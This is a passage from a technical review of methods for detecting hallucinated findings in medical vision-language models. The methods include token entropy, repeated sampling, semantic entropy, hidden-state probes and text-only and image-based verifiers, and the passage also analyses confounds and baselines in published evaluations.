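Taking the average or the maximum over the J tokens of an answer gives four scores:

- AvgProb = −(1/J) Σₜ log P(yₜ)
- MaxProb = maxₜ (−log P(yₜ))
- AvgEnt = (1/J) Σₜ Hₜ
- MaxEnt = maxₜ Hₜ

All the probabilities depend on the image, the prompt and the earlier tokens. Despite the names, a higher AvgProb or MaxProb means the text was less probable.

Suppose a generator writes "There is a small right pleural effusion" and gives "right" a probability of 0.5 and the other six words 0.99 each. MaxProb, the largest negative log probability of any word, is 0.69, but AvgProb, the mean, is only 0.11 because it includes the six high-probability words. MaxProb is more sensitive to a single uncertain word, but it also rises when the generator splits probability between two ways of wording the same finding, such as "enlarged heart" and "cardiomegaly".

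Token-probability scores require almost no extra computation, since the generator already computes the probabilities. They contain less information than the hidden states because the model calculates them from its final hidden state.

### Repeated sampling

If a finding comes from the scan, it should recur when the generator writes the report again. Zhang and colleagues' RadFlag uses this idea. The generator writes a candidate report at a low temperature, which keeps its word choices nearly fixed, then several more at a higher temperature, which makes its choices more random. GPT-4 counts how many of the extra reports support each sentence of the candidate, and RadFlag flags sentences with little support.

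Zhang and colleagues tested RadFlag on 208 chest X-ray studies. In reports generated by MedVersa, it flagged 28% of the fabricated sentences, and 73% of its flags were correct. For RaDialog's reports, the figures were 24% and 71%. RadFlag worked well on sentences about devices and bones, but on sentences about the lungs, pleura and heart, which make up most of a chest X-ray report, it flagged about as many accurate sentences as fabricated ones.

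The method needs some tuning. Zhang and colleagues chose the higher temperature by reading sample reports, and settled on 0.5 for MedVersa and 5.0 for RaDialog. The method also requires many GPT-4 comparisons. Checking an eight-sentence candidate report against ten extra reports takes 80.

SelfCheckGPT is a similar method for text-only models. One version, SelfCheckGPT-NLI, uses a small entailment model instead of GPT-4 and measures how often the other samples contradict each sentence.

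### Semantic entropy

Sampled answers can differ in wording and still mean the same thing. Semantic entropy therefore groups the answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. Two answers belong to the same group if each entails the other. In the simplest version, discrete semantic entropy (DSE), pᵢ is the share of answers in group i:

DSE = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₁₀ pᵢ

With 15 answers, DSE is 0 if they all agree, 0.22 if they split 12 to 3, and 1.18 if they all differ.

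Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy*, used DSE to decide which questions a model should answer. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 the same 706 questions about radiology images, 15 times each, and discarded questions with a DSE above 0.3. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 51.7% to 76.3%, but only 334 questions remained. GPT-4.1 started at 54.8% and had 499 questions left. The paper's text gives its accuracy after filtering as 63.8%, but the results for the two datasets combine to 68.3%, so two digits were probably swapped.

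In the larger dataset, roughly two thirds of GPT-4o's gain in accuracy came from a change in the mix of questions, because the filter discarded most of those about abnormalities. GPT-4o correctly answered 13.6% of the 125 questions that asked what was abnormal. The other 375 asked about the type of scan, the imaging plane or the organ, and it answered 70% to 82% of each kind correctly. The filter kept 11 of the questions about abnormalities and 294 of the others. Discarding the same number of each kind at random would have raised accuracy from 59.0% to about 72.6%, compared with 79.0% with the filter.

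The abnormality questions most resemble the findings in a report, and the filter did little to improve accuracy on them. GPT-4o answered 4 of its 11 remaining questions correctly. GPT-4.1 answered 3 of its 31 correctly, a lower rate than before filtering.

Comparing every pair of answers in both directions takes 210 checks per question. Wienholt and colleagues put the total cost for GPT-4o at about $0.72 per question, of which $0.61 was for the checks. If the checks run in parallel, the whole process takes about six seconds.

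### Semantic entropy with an altered image

A generator that answers from language habits may give the same answer every time, so its semantic entropy will be low even when it is wrong. Liao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *UniVRSE*, try to expose such answers by also asking about a noisy copy of the image. They calculate the probability of each group of answers, c, for the original image v and the noisy image v′, and combine the two:

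P_new(c) = softmax[(1 + λ) P(c | v) − λ P(c | v′)]

Softmax rescales the results into probabilities that add up to 1. The weight λ controls how much the noisy image affects the results, and Liao and colleagues set it to 1. The entropy of P_new is the detector's score.

Suppose a model answers "effusion" with probability 0.9 and "no effusion" with probability 0.1. If the noise doesn't change these probabilities, P_new is 0.69 for "effusion" and 0.31 for "no effusion", and its entropy is 0.62 (using natural logarithms). If the noise makes both answers equally likely, P_new is 0.83 and 0.17, and its entropy is 0.45. The entropy is therefore higher when the answer did not depend on the image, whereas ordinary semantic entropy would be 0.33 in both cases.

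An earlier version, called VASE, worked only on short answers. UniVRSE also handles reports by splitting them into claims and having a language model turn each claim into a question for the generator. Liao and colleagues tested it on reports from three medical models:

| Detector | AUROC on CheXpert Plus | AUROC on IU-Xray |
|---|---|---|
| MaxEnt | 0.54–0.59 | 0.55–0.60 |
| RadFlag | 0.56–0.58 | 0.56–0.74 |
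| Semantic entropy | 0.57–0.60 | 0.58–0.80 |
| UniVRSE | 0.59–0.63 | 0.63–0.82 |

The altered image helped in every case, but only by 0.01 to 0.05. On CheXpert Plus, no detector in the table did much better than guessing. As Liao and colleagues acknowledge, the score measures the model's uncertainty about the question, not the truth of a particular answer. If a report says there is an effusion and the model confidently answers "no effusion", the false claim could still get a low score.

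### Nine detectors on endoscopy images

*A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (Lawal, Oli and colleagues, 2026) compared nine detectors on five vision-language models. It used the Gut-VLM dataset from *Hallucination-Aware Multimodal Benchmark for Gastrointestinal Image Analysis with Large Vision-Language Models* (Khanal, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2025). To build the dataset, GPT-4o described 1,816 images of the digestive tract, and four gastroenterologists corrected the descriptions. ChatGPT then extracted answers to the same twelve questions for every image, on topics such as the part of the digestive tract, the number of polyps, the color and position of abnormalities, and the presence of bleeding or instruments.

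Lawal and colleagues put these questions to the five models. Their test set of 366 images gave 4,392 questions. They labelled an answer as hallucinated if its GREEN score against the experts' answer was below 1. By this rule, the share of hallucinated answers ranged from 44% for Lingshu-32B to 77% for MedGemma-4B. The four sampling methods used ten extra answers per question. The only white-box method was ReXTrust, which Lawal and colleagues retrained for each model on up to 2,400 labelled answers about other images.

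| AUROC | MedGemma-4B | LLaVA-Med-7B | LLaVA-v1.6-7B | MedGemma-27B | Lingshu-32B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadFlag | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| SelfCheckGPT-NLI | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| AvgProb | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| AvgEnt | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| MaxProb | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| MaxEnt | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
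| Semantic entropy | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| VASE | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| ReXTrust | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

ReXTrust came first on every model. Its lead over the best alternative ranged from 9.5 to 33.5 points on a 100-point scale and averaged 19.5. RadFlag was near or below chance throughout. On MedGemma-4B, it usually gave wrong answers lower scores than right ones.

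The ranking of the other methods seems to depend on the task. Liao and colleagues also tested MedGemma-4B on questions about radiology images, where semantic entropy scored 0.72, RadFlag 0.70 and MaxEnt 0.59. This is almost the reverse of their order on endoscopy for the same model. Using a temperature of 1.0 for every model may also have lowered RadFlag's scores, since Zhang and colleagues needed very different settings for their two generators.

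### Confident confabulation

Lawal and colleagues attribute the failures of the other methods largely to confident confabulation, in which a model gives the same wrong answer nearly every time or assigns it a high probability. In their example, an image shows the cecum, the pouch at the start of the large intestine. Lingshu-32B answered "Colon" in eight of ten samples and "Cecum" in the other two. SelfCheckGPT-NLI gave "Colon" a score of 0.105 on a scale from 0 (no contradiction) to 1, which ranked it among the safest answers. Methods based on token probabilities can fail in the same way, because confidence in a wrong answer raises its probability and lowers the entropy.

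Doctors often count the cecum as part of the colon, in which case "colon" in this example is imprecise but not false. Lingshu-32B's answers averaged three words, so many may have lacked the detail needed to judge them.

Lawal and colleagues counted a hallucinated answer as a confident confabulation if at least 80% of the samples agreed. The rate among hallucinated answers was 8.9% overall, 20.4% for Lingshu-32B, 15.3% for MedGemma-4B and 11.6% for MedGemma-27B. These three models account for nearly all the cases, so the two LLaVA models must have had almost none. Confident confabulation is a weakness of sampling methods, but it cannot explain why RadFlag scored only 0.47 and 0.46 on the LLaVA models.

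### Does the probe detect fabrication or difficult questions?

ReXTrust's lead in the endoscopy study would probably be smaller in report writing. Every image came with the same twelve questions, and some were surely much harder than others. Unlike the other eight methods, ReXTrust was trained on labelled answers to these questions, so it could learn which ones a model usually gets wrong.

A detector could come close to ReXTrust's AUROC of 0.90 on LLaVA-Med just by recognizing which question was asked. If a model answered six of the questions wrongly 95% of the time and the other six wrongly 20% of the time, its overall error rate would be 57.5%, about the same as LLaVA-Med's 57.3%. A detector that gave every answer to the six hard questions a high score and every other answer a low score would then have an AUROC of 0.88 without using the image or the answer. These per-question error rates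 are invented, but Lawal and colleagues do not report a question-only baseline that would rule out this explanation for ReXTrust's result.

ReXTrust could easily have recognized the questions, because its input included the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. It could also have learned which answers are usually wrong, such as "yes" to a question about something rare. Lawal and colleagues kept all twelve questions about an image in the same part of the training data. This prevented the probe from recognizing images, but not from recognizing questions.

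*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) includes this kind of baseline for text-only models. Hidden states improved the prediction of correct answers by at most about 3 percentage points over the best baseline built from the prompt, a gain within the noise. The baselines were hard to beat because they included the question's category, which the researchers had designed to reflect difficulty.

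The labels may also have favored ReXTrust. GREEN was trained on radiology reports, and Liao and colleagues found that its accuracy fell from 93% on radiology answers to 76% on pathology answers. It could be similarly low on endoscopy. ReXTrust could have learned any systematic mistakes in GREEN's labels, as it could with GPT-4o's labels for X-ray reports. An omission can also lower a GREEN score below 1, so some "hallucinated" answers may have been incomplete rather than false.

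Recognizing the question helps little in report writing because the request is nearly always the same. ReXTrust's 7.5-point lead over RadFlag on MedVersa's reports is therefore probably a better guide for radiology than the 19.5-point figure. However, ReXTrust was a trained detector and RadFlag an untrained one, so training may explain some of that lead.

A statement's position in a report can be another shortcut. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, studied captions of everyday photographs, where models tend to invent objects late in the text. Ranking objects only by how late they appeared gave an average AUROC of 0.80 across six models, compared with 0.81 for the best of five white-box scores. The white-box scores were fixed formulas, such as the share of attention on the image, not trained probes.

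Chen and colleagues then moved an object closer to the start by deleting the sentences before it, and recalculated the scores. The scores fell, and for the two attention-based formulas, position alone explained 93% and 98% of the drop. A detector for radiology reports should therefore have to beat a baseline that uses only position.

### A verifier that reads only text

A fairer comparison would train every detector on the same labels, as *Process Reward Models for Sentence-Level Verification of LVLM Radiology Reports* (Thomas, Varma and colleagues, 2025) did for chest X-ray reports. A process reward model is a language model trained to judge each step of a piece of work. Researchers first used such models to check mathematical reasoning, and this paper adapted them to check each sentence of a report.

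Their verifier receives the reason for the examination, the imaging technique, any comparison studies, the report's sentences up to the one in question, and its own verdicts on the earlier sentences. It then estimates the probability that the current sentence is correct, without ever receiving the X-ray.

Thomas and colleagues trained two sizes of this verifier on reports by MAIRA-2, using about 200,000 examples. An automatic entailment model called RadNLI labelled a sentence correct if any sentence in the reference report entailed it. They used the same labels to train ReXTrust on MAIRA-2's hidden states and a small network on 13 token statistics, such as entropy and sentence length. They then tested the verifiers and ReXTrust on reports by CheXagent-8B without retraining.

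| Detector | Input | AUROC on MAIRA-2 | AUROC on CheXagent-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network on token statistics | Token probabilities and sentence length | 0.701 | – |
| ReXTrust | Hidden states | 0.819 | 0.411 |
| Process reward model, 0.5 billion parameters | Text | 0.834 | 0.729 |
| Process reward model, 3 billion parameters | Text | 0.841 | 0.754 |

ReXTrust clearly outperformed the detector based on token statistics. Both were trained on the same sentences, so this comparison is better evidence for hidden states than the endoscopy study. But a verifier that could not see the patient's X-ray did at least as well as ReXTrust. The differences on MAIRA-2 are small and the confidence intervals overlap.

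A text-only verifier cannot check whether a particular patient has an effusion, but it can learn which statements usually match the reference reports, such as "no pneumothorax". ReXTrust may have learned the same pattern from the hidden states, so its score does not show that it compares the text with the image. Future tests of probes should include a text-only verifier as a baseline.

The CheXagent results overstate the process reward model's advantage over ReXTrust. ReXTrust classified every sentence as correct, and its AUROC was worse than guessing. But different models represent information differently, so there was little reason to expect a probe trained on one model's hidden states to work on another's. The usual remedy is to train a new probe, which requires new labels. The process reward model doesn't need them, though its performance also fell.

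Thomas and colleagues also used the verifier to filter reports. Discarding the lowest-scoring 10% raised the average CheXbert score of the rest only slightly, from 0.329 to 0.344.

### Verifiers that look at the image

Some verifiers compare the report directly with the scan. In *Phrase-grounded Fact-checking for Automatically Generated Chest X-ray Reports*, Mahmood, Machado-Reyes and colleagues (2025) built one that takes a chest X-ray and a finding and predicts whether the finding is real and where it is. They made the false training examples by reversing a real finding ("edema" becomes "no edema"), moving it elsewhere in the image, or replacing it with a different one. This gave them more than 27 million examples.

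The verifier classified 90% to 94% of findings correctly on four collections of X-rays, but high accuracy was easier to reach because most of the examples were false. In MS-CXR, about 90% were false. If the test set had the same mix, calling every finding false would have been right about 90% of the time, compared with the verifier's 94%. The VinDr-CXR result is more convincing, since about 73% of its examples were false and the verifier was right 90% of the time.

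Mahmood and colleagues also compared the verifier's error estimates for seven report generators with estimates based on the true findings, and reported an agreement of 0.997 out of 1. Because the published figures are averages for each generator, they show that the verifier can rank generators, but not that it can identify the false finding in a particular report. The method does not cover omissions or errors of severity.

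Song, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Clinical Hallucinations in LVLMs via Counterfactual Visual Grounding Uncertainty*, use a vision-language model with 2 billion parameters to search the scan for each structure or abnormality that the text mentions. It draws a box around the item and gives a confidence, s⁺. It then searches for something that should be in a different place, such as the left kidney if the text mentions the right one, and gives a second confidence, s⁻. The final score is:

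U = 1 − (s⁺ − IoU · s⁻)

IoU measures the overlap between the two boxes, from 0 (none) to 1 (identical). If the verifier marks the same area for both kidneys, it has not really found either, so the overlap raises the score.

In one example, the verifier detected a brain tumor with a confidence of 0.839 and detected nothing for the alternative, "a normal brain", so U was 0.161. In another, the text described a normal right kidney, which the verifier detected with a confidence of 0.536. But it detected the alternative, "thoracic cavity", with a confidence of 0.954, and the boxes overlapped. U was 0.815, and the method correctly flagged the statement.

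The method worked much better on MRI than on CT. On MRI, it caught 92% to 97% of hallucinations, and 90% to 94% of its flags were correct. On CT, it caught 60% to 63%, and 60% to 68% of its flags were correct. About half of the test examples were hallucinated, so random flags would have been right about half the time. Asking GPT-5.1 to check the text did about as well on CT. Song and colleagues induced the errors by giving the generators contradictory labels, and natural errors may be harder to catch.

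A similar system called CoEV separately checks whether a claim is true and whether the image supports it, then rewrites the sentences it classifies as hallucinated. It extracts only positive claims (*Hallucination Detection and Correction in Medical VLMs via Counter-Evidence Verification*, 2026), so it would miss a false "no pneumothorax."

An image-based verifier can draw a box on the scan for the radiologist to check, while a probe gives only a score. But the verifier sometimes misreads the scan too, and a faint shadow that misleads the generator may also mislead the verifier.

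### When the vendor hides the internals

The options for a closed product depend on what the vendor exposes. If the interface returns token probabilities, a hospital can use their entropy. If the hospital can run the product repeatedly on the same scan and the output varies, it can use sampling. Many finished products deliver only one report, so the hospital has to check that report with a separate verifier or probe an open observer model, as O'Neill and colleagues did.

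*Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (Singh, Paudel and Roy, 2026) tested the second approach on text. A small open model read a source document and another model's answer, and a detector used 18 kinds of measurement of the small model's processing. The most useful was how much each part of the network attended to the source. On RAGTruth, a collection of answers and summaries by six models, the AUROC was 0.81 to 0.84 across seven open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The smallest model scored 0.83, so a hospital would not need expensive hardware.

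ReDeEP, an earlier white-box detector that uses the hidden states of the model that wrote the text, had an AUROC of about 0.73 to 0.75 on the same collection. This does not show that detection from outside the writing model is better, because Singh and colleagues used many more measurements, including the output of an existing hallucination detector. They also report results for each of the six writing models, but the processed dataset did not record which model wrote each text, so they had to divide the test data into artificial groups. These results therefore cannot show whether their detector works equally well on every writing model.

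The approach scored 0.95 to 0.99 on MedHallu, a set of medical questions. These scores are probably inflated. According to *PARALLAX* (2026), GPT-4 wrote MedHallu's pairs of answers with access to the reference answer, so a detector can succeed by measuring how closely an answer's wording matches the reference. On a collection outside the training data, with much longer sources, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on sound text and the accuracy on unsupported text) was only 67% to 70%.

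*Grounding Probes* (2026) also uses an open model to read text generated by closed models. Each probe works with only one open model, layer and numerical precision, so changing the open model means collecting the hidden states again, which takes less than an hour on a data-center graphics card. False alarms and missed errors became more of a problem when errors were rare. On two generators that hallucinated in about 10% of their responses, the probe's F1 at a threshold of 0.5 was only 0.40.

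All these studies used written sources. For X-ray reports, the observer would have to be a vision-language model, such as MAIRA-2. The hospital would also need labels for the closed product's findings, and the probe's accuracy would be limited by how well the observer reads X-rays.

### Comparing the options

Hospitals can combine methods. Chen and colleagues found that adding weaker detectors to stronger ones improved the area under the precision-recall curve by up to 7.6%, which suggests that the detectors catch partly different errors. A probe and an image-based verifier may work well together in radiology, because the verifier analyzes the scan independently of the generator.

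| Method | Access needed | Cost of checking a report | Training data | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on hidden states | Generator's weights | Very low | Labelled findings for each generator | Can learn question type or usual wording; needs retraining for a new generator |
| Token probability and entropy | Token probabilities | Almost none | None | Misses confident errors; reacts to doubt about wording |
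| RadFlag and SelfCheckGPT | Repeated runs on the same scan | Several extra reports and many comparisons | None, apart from a small set for choosing a threshold | Misses errors that recur in every sample |
| Semantic entropy | Repeated runs; some versions also need token probabilities | High; about $0.72 per question for GPT-4o | None, apart from a small set for choosing a threshold | Misses consistent errors; discarded most abnormality questions |
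| Semantic entropy with altered images | Repeated runs on original and altered scans, and token probabilities | About twice as many runs | None, apart from a small set for choosing a threshold | Measures doubt about a question, not the truth of the claim |
| Process reward model | Report text and clinical context | One run of a small language model | About 200,000 automatically labelled examples | Cannot see the scan |
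| Image-based verifier | Report text and scan | One or more runs of a small image model | Findings with marked locations | Weak on CT; most evidence comes from artificial errors |
| Open model reading a closed model's text | Report text and its source | One run of the open model | Labelled text for each open model | Less accurate on long sources and when errors are rare |

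## Testing what the probe has learned

A probe learns whatever separates findings labelled as fabricated from the rest. If a generator fabricates effusions more often than it wrongly describes a heart as normal, a probe can score well by recognizing the word "effusion". A property that accompanies fabrication in this way is called a confound. Confounds may partly explain ReXTrust's AUROC of 0.875, and a detector that relies on them could fail at a hospital where they don't accompany fabrication.

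### Confounds and their controls

| Confound | How it can raise the score | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Type of finding | Generators fabricate some findings far more often than others | A baseline that knows only the type; AUROC within each type |
| Normal or abnormal | Statements that a condition is absent are usually right, especially on normal studies | Separate AUROCs for positive and negative statements, and for normal and abnormal studies |
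| Length | Longer statements contain more that can be wrong | A baseline that knows only the length; comparisons between statements of similar length |
| Position in the report | Errors may become more common towards the end | A baseline that knows only the position; comparisons at the same position |
| Wording | Some phrases are nearly always unsupported | A classifier that receives only the text |
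| Hospital style | Hospitals differ in patients, equipment and phrasing | AUROC within each hospital; a test on a new hospital |
| One generator's habits | A probe may learn one model's typical mistakes | The same procedure on another generator |
| Language habits in place of image evidence | The score may not depend on the X-ray at all | A swapped or blank image |

A confound such as statement type can raise a detector's AUROC well above chance. Suppose a test set contains 100 statements that an effusion is present, 50 of them fabricated, and 100 statements that the heart is normal, 10 of them fabricated. A detector that gives every effusion statement the same high score and every heart statement the same low one has an AUROC of 0.74 overall, but only 0.5 within each type. A probe would have to exceed 0.74 on this test set to show that it had learned more than the type.

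*Grounding Probes*, which uses an open model to read text written by other models, reports several of these controls. Its best probe had an AUROC of 0.894 on the whole RAGTruth collection but averaged 0.859 across the three kinds of writing task, because unsupported content is much more common in some tasks than in others. Length alone gave an AUROC of 0.664, but comparing only responses of similar length had a smaller effect on the probe, lowering its AUROC to 0.881.

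In a radiology report, these properties overlap because radiologists tend to describe organs in a customary order and often mention normal ones briefly. It therefore makes sense to combine type, length, position and hospital in one simple baseline and measure how much the probe adds to it.

Chest X-ray studies have not settled whether a probe trained on some types of finding works on others, but Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) tested a similar question on generated academic references in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*. They trained probes to detect errors in five parts of a reference: authors, title, year, venue and DOI (a publication's permanent identifier). Each probe had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.92 on its own part, but only 0.46 to 0.59 on the others. If the same is true of clinical findings, a probe trained mostly on effusions may be useless for breathing tubes, and an average score across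 all finding types would hide this.

### A baseline that sees only the text

A text-only baseline learns from the same labels as the probe but receives only the words. Ben-Levi and colleagues included one in their study of answers that do not depend on the image, using a Naive Bayes classifier, which treats each word as a separate clue. They compared it with linear probes on two sets of radiology questions. The matched set contained only pairs of reworded questions with opposite labels, and the unmatched set contained all the labelled answers.

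| | Linear probe | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, unmatched | 68% | 75% |
| Smaller model, matched | 75% | 62% |
| Larger model, unmatched | 61% | 77% |
| Larger model, matched | 72% | 59% |

On the unmatched examples, a text classifier using only the words predicted the label better than probes on the hidden states. Matching the examples removed much of the classifier's advantage, and the probes then did better. The probes therefore detected something that this classifier missed, but an ordinary test set would not have shown this.

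Naive Bayes is a weak baseline, and so is the one in *Structural Graph Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2026), which averages the word vectors in each question and answer. Averaging discards word order, so "left effusion, no right effusion" and "right effusion, no left effusion" get the same vector. A language model trained on the text can do much better. Asadi and colleagues trained one with 3 billion parameters on ReXVQA, a large set of chest X-ray questions, with the images removed, and it outperformed all the leading image-reading models they tested on the held-out questions. The text-only verifier that matched ReXTrust on MAIRA-2's reports is a similarly strong baseline, and probably the right kind for radiology.

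Some errors can be detected without a model. For example, *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* counts false comparisons by searching for phrases about change over time. If such errors make up a large share of the fabricated findings, a probe can raise its score by learning a few phrases.

The most thorough control is to compare identical statements about different patients. A test set could contain "There is a small left pleural effusion" 50 times where the X-ray supports it and 50 times where it does not, so type, length and wording would be the same in both groups. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) uses this design in part of its test. For each of 13 chest X-ray findings, that part included 50 patients who had the finding and 50 who did not. A medical language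 model that received no images got 46% of the answers right, below the 50% it would have scored by always answering no. In another part, where every finding was present, the same model scored 92% because it usually answered yes.

Tests of a probe also need to account for normal findings. Corbière and colleagues compared report generators with a fixed template that ignores the image and describes everything as normal. On abdominal CT, no generator made fewer significant errors than the template. A probe could therefore score well on such data by flagging every abnormality and passing every normal statement. Reports of a specific abnormality can be just as uninformative. The CT generator CT-CHAT reported atelectasis in 57% of the chest studies whose reference report mentioned it and in 49% of those whose reference did not. Its statement that atelectasis is present therefore provides almost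 no information about the patient, so a detector has to find that information elsewhere in the hidden states.

### Removing or swapping the image

A blank image can show which statements a generator would make without the patient's image, but the generator often defaults to normal findings, as five generators did in an example from Liu and colleagues. Lotfinia and colleagues saw a similar default in yes-or-no answers. When they replaced the X-ray with random noise or a photograph of a cat, the three multimodal models that normally used the image either answered no or gave no answer. A correct "no pneumothorax" would therefore stay the same whether or not the model had based it on the original X-ray.

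Swapping in another patient's X-ray is more informative. Lotfinia and colleagues made two swaps for each question, one with an X-ray from a patient with the same answer and one with an X-ray from a patient with the opposite answer. A model that uses the relevant evidence should change its answer only in the second case.

The general-purpose model Gemma-4-26B changed 54% of its correct answers when the right answer changed and 22% when only the patient changed, so it evidently used the image, though not very reliably. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 15% and 14% in the same two cases, so its answers responded to the change of image but hardly at all to the finding. LLaVA-Med-7B always answered yes. Models that used the image were no more confident when a correct answer depended on the part of the X-ray that radiologists had marked, which is a reason not to treat confidence as a sign of image evidence.

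The same design could test a probe. Researchers would keep the sentence "There is a small left pleural effusion", feed it through the generator with a different patient's X-ray, and read the probe's score again. If the score depends on whether the image supports the sentence, it should rise when the new patient has no effusion and stay low when they have a similar one. A probe that reacts only to wording would give nearly the same score each time. The artificial pairing might itself disturb the hidden states, but using an X-ray from a patient with a similar effusion would show how much.

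A detector can also compare the generator's hidden states with and without the image. On radiology questions, Ben-Levi and colleagues' probes were far more accurate when given the difference between the two. A hospital could do the same by running its generator twice. However, the labels in that study also depended on what the model wrote without the image, so the hidden states from that run may have revealed the label. A fair test of this method would need labels from radiologists.

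### Another hospital and another generator

Hospital style can affect a probe even if the reports are worded identically. Lotfinia and colleagues cite earlier work in which image classifiers relied on scanner artifacts and on technical signals that happened to accompany disease. A generator's hidden states may contain the same signals. Holding out a whole hospital controls for this, but holding out individual patients does not, because patients at one hospital share the equipment.

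Plain probes have done badly in some tests of this kind. *VIB-Probe* (2026) reports that an ordinary hidden-state probe on vision-language models performed 32.4% worse on one collection when the type of data changed. The probes in *Grounding Probes* scored 0.84 to 0.94 on question answering in a new collection, HaluEval, but only 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries, even though their training data had included summaries.

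Changing the generator was much less of a problem in that study because the observer model stayed the same. Leaving one of six generators out of training lowered performance by at most about 0.02. The researchers also found a flaw in the usual version of this test. All six generators had answered the same prompts, so the held-out generator's prompts remained in the training set. Removing those prompts made little difference in their case. In radiology, the equivalent would be to exclude an X-ray from training if any generator's report on it appears in the test set.

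### Benchmarks that give the answer away

*PARALLAX*, a study from May 2026, tested 22 detection methods on six collections of text and found that four were badly flawed. Those four supply a correct answer and a false one in advance instead of using answers that the model wrote freely. The correct and false answers often differ systematically in wording.

To measure how much wording helps identify false answers, the researchers built TxtEmb, which compares the words of a false answer with those of the reference answer and uses no hidden states. Its AUROC was 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on legal questions, 0.71 on the medical collection MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Because TxtEmb needs the reference answer, which a real detector would not have, these scores do not measure how well a usable text-only detector would perform.

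DRIFT, the study's own probe, reads how the hidden state changes between several upper layers. It scored 0.96 on HaluEval's prepared answers but 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers to questions from the same collection. A clinical probe tested only on reports with inserted errors could show a similar drop on reports the model writes itself.

Probes did beat TxtEmb on HaluBench, which *PARALLAX* treats as free of the flaw. DRIFT and a simple probe called SAPLMA both scored 0.91, compared with 0.77 for TxtEmb. Each averaged 0.88 over 12 language models.

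*PARALLAX* reaches its most pessimistic conclusion on RAGTruth, where it reports that all methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57. However, its own results include one method at 0.78 and another at 0.39, and *Grounding Probes* later reached 0.88 to 0.89 on the same collection. The amount of training data probably explains much of the gap between the two papers. *PARALLAX* used about 400 responses to train probes that could have more than 49,000 inputs, while *Grounding Probes* used 15,090 responses and limited how closely the probe could fit them. *PARALLAX* is also inconsistent about MedHallu, giving DRIFT's score as 0.55 in one place and 0.89 in another. Its warning about prepared answers is well supported, but its individual scores call for some caution.

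### Four medical question-answering models

*Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, July 2026) shows how a confound can remain even when models write their own answers. The study tested three medical language models and one general model on about 21,000 questions each. The questions came from two collections of medical exams, MedMCQA and MedQA, and two based on research papers, PubMedQA-labeled and PubMedQA-artificial.

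The probe is linear and reads neurons, the individual units inside a layer's feed-forward network, around the point where the model begins its answer. Each layer of these models has 11,008 or 14,336 neurons. With all four collections combined, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.86.

The signal was spread across many neurons. Vankadaru and colleagues ranked neurons by how well each separated right answers from wrong ones, then compared the best neurons with random sets of the same size. The selected neurons did better in sets of fewer than about 50, but random sets did as well by about 300. For the model BioMistral, 500 random neurons gave an AUROC of 0.807, compared with 0.808 for the best selected set and 0.769 for the whole layer. Adding neurons beyond about 750 made the probe worse, presumably because it began to fit accidental patterns.

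Vankadaru and colleagues conclude that models represent hallucination in a distributed and redundant way. But a probe could produce a similar result by detecting which collection a question came from. Exam questions and research questions look different, and such a broad difference would probably affect a large share of the neurons. It would also help the probe predict errors, because error rates differ greatly between the two kinds of question. Meditron, one of the medical models, gave wrong answers to 71% of the MedMCQA questions and 74% of the MedQA questions, but only 5% of those in PubMedQA-artificial.

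The published counts are enough to calculate the AUROC of a detector that scores each answer solely by its collection's error rate. The table compares this AUROC with the combined result and with those of probes that Vankadaru and colleagues trained and tested within one collection.

| Model | All collections | Knows only the collection | Within MedMCQA | Within MedQA | Within PubMedQA-labeled | Within PubMedQA-artificial |
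|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Meditron | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| PMC-LLaMA | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.97 |

For Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, a prediction based only on which collection a question came from is nearly as good as the probe's. Within the exams, which supplied almost three quarters of the questions, their probes were only slightly better than guessing.

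This is hard to see in the combined AUROC because it compares every wrong answer with every right one, and for Meditron only 24% of those pairs come from the same collection. A detector that ranked the other 76% only by the collections' error rates, and ranked the 24% as well as the separate probes did, would have an AUROC of 0.795, while Meditron's actual score was 0.796. Recognizing the collection is therefore enough to explain the gap between 0.80 and the much lower exam scores, although this does not prove that the probe works this way.

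The same problem affects precision. Vankadaru and colleagues report that the Meditron probe can find 90% of the wrong answers with a precision of 74%, which they consider useful in practice. Flagging every exam question would find 95% of the wrong answers with a precision of 73%.

Llama 3.1's probe, by contrast, scored 0.86 and 0.79 within the exams, well above what the collection alone can explain. It also transferred between the exams, with AUROCs of 0.76 in one direction and 0.82 in the other. Meditron's probes scored 0.51 and 0.53 on the same tests. Transfer between exams and research questions was usually poor for all four models, with exceptions such as Llama's MedMCQA probe, which scored 0.86 on PubMedQA-artificial.

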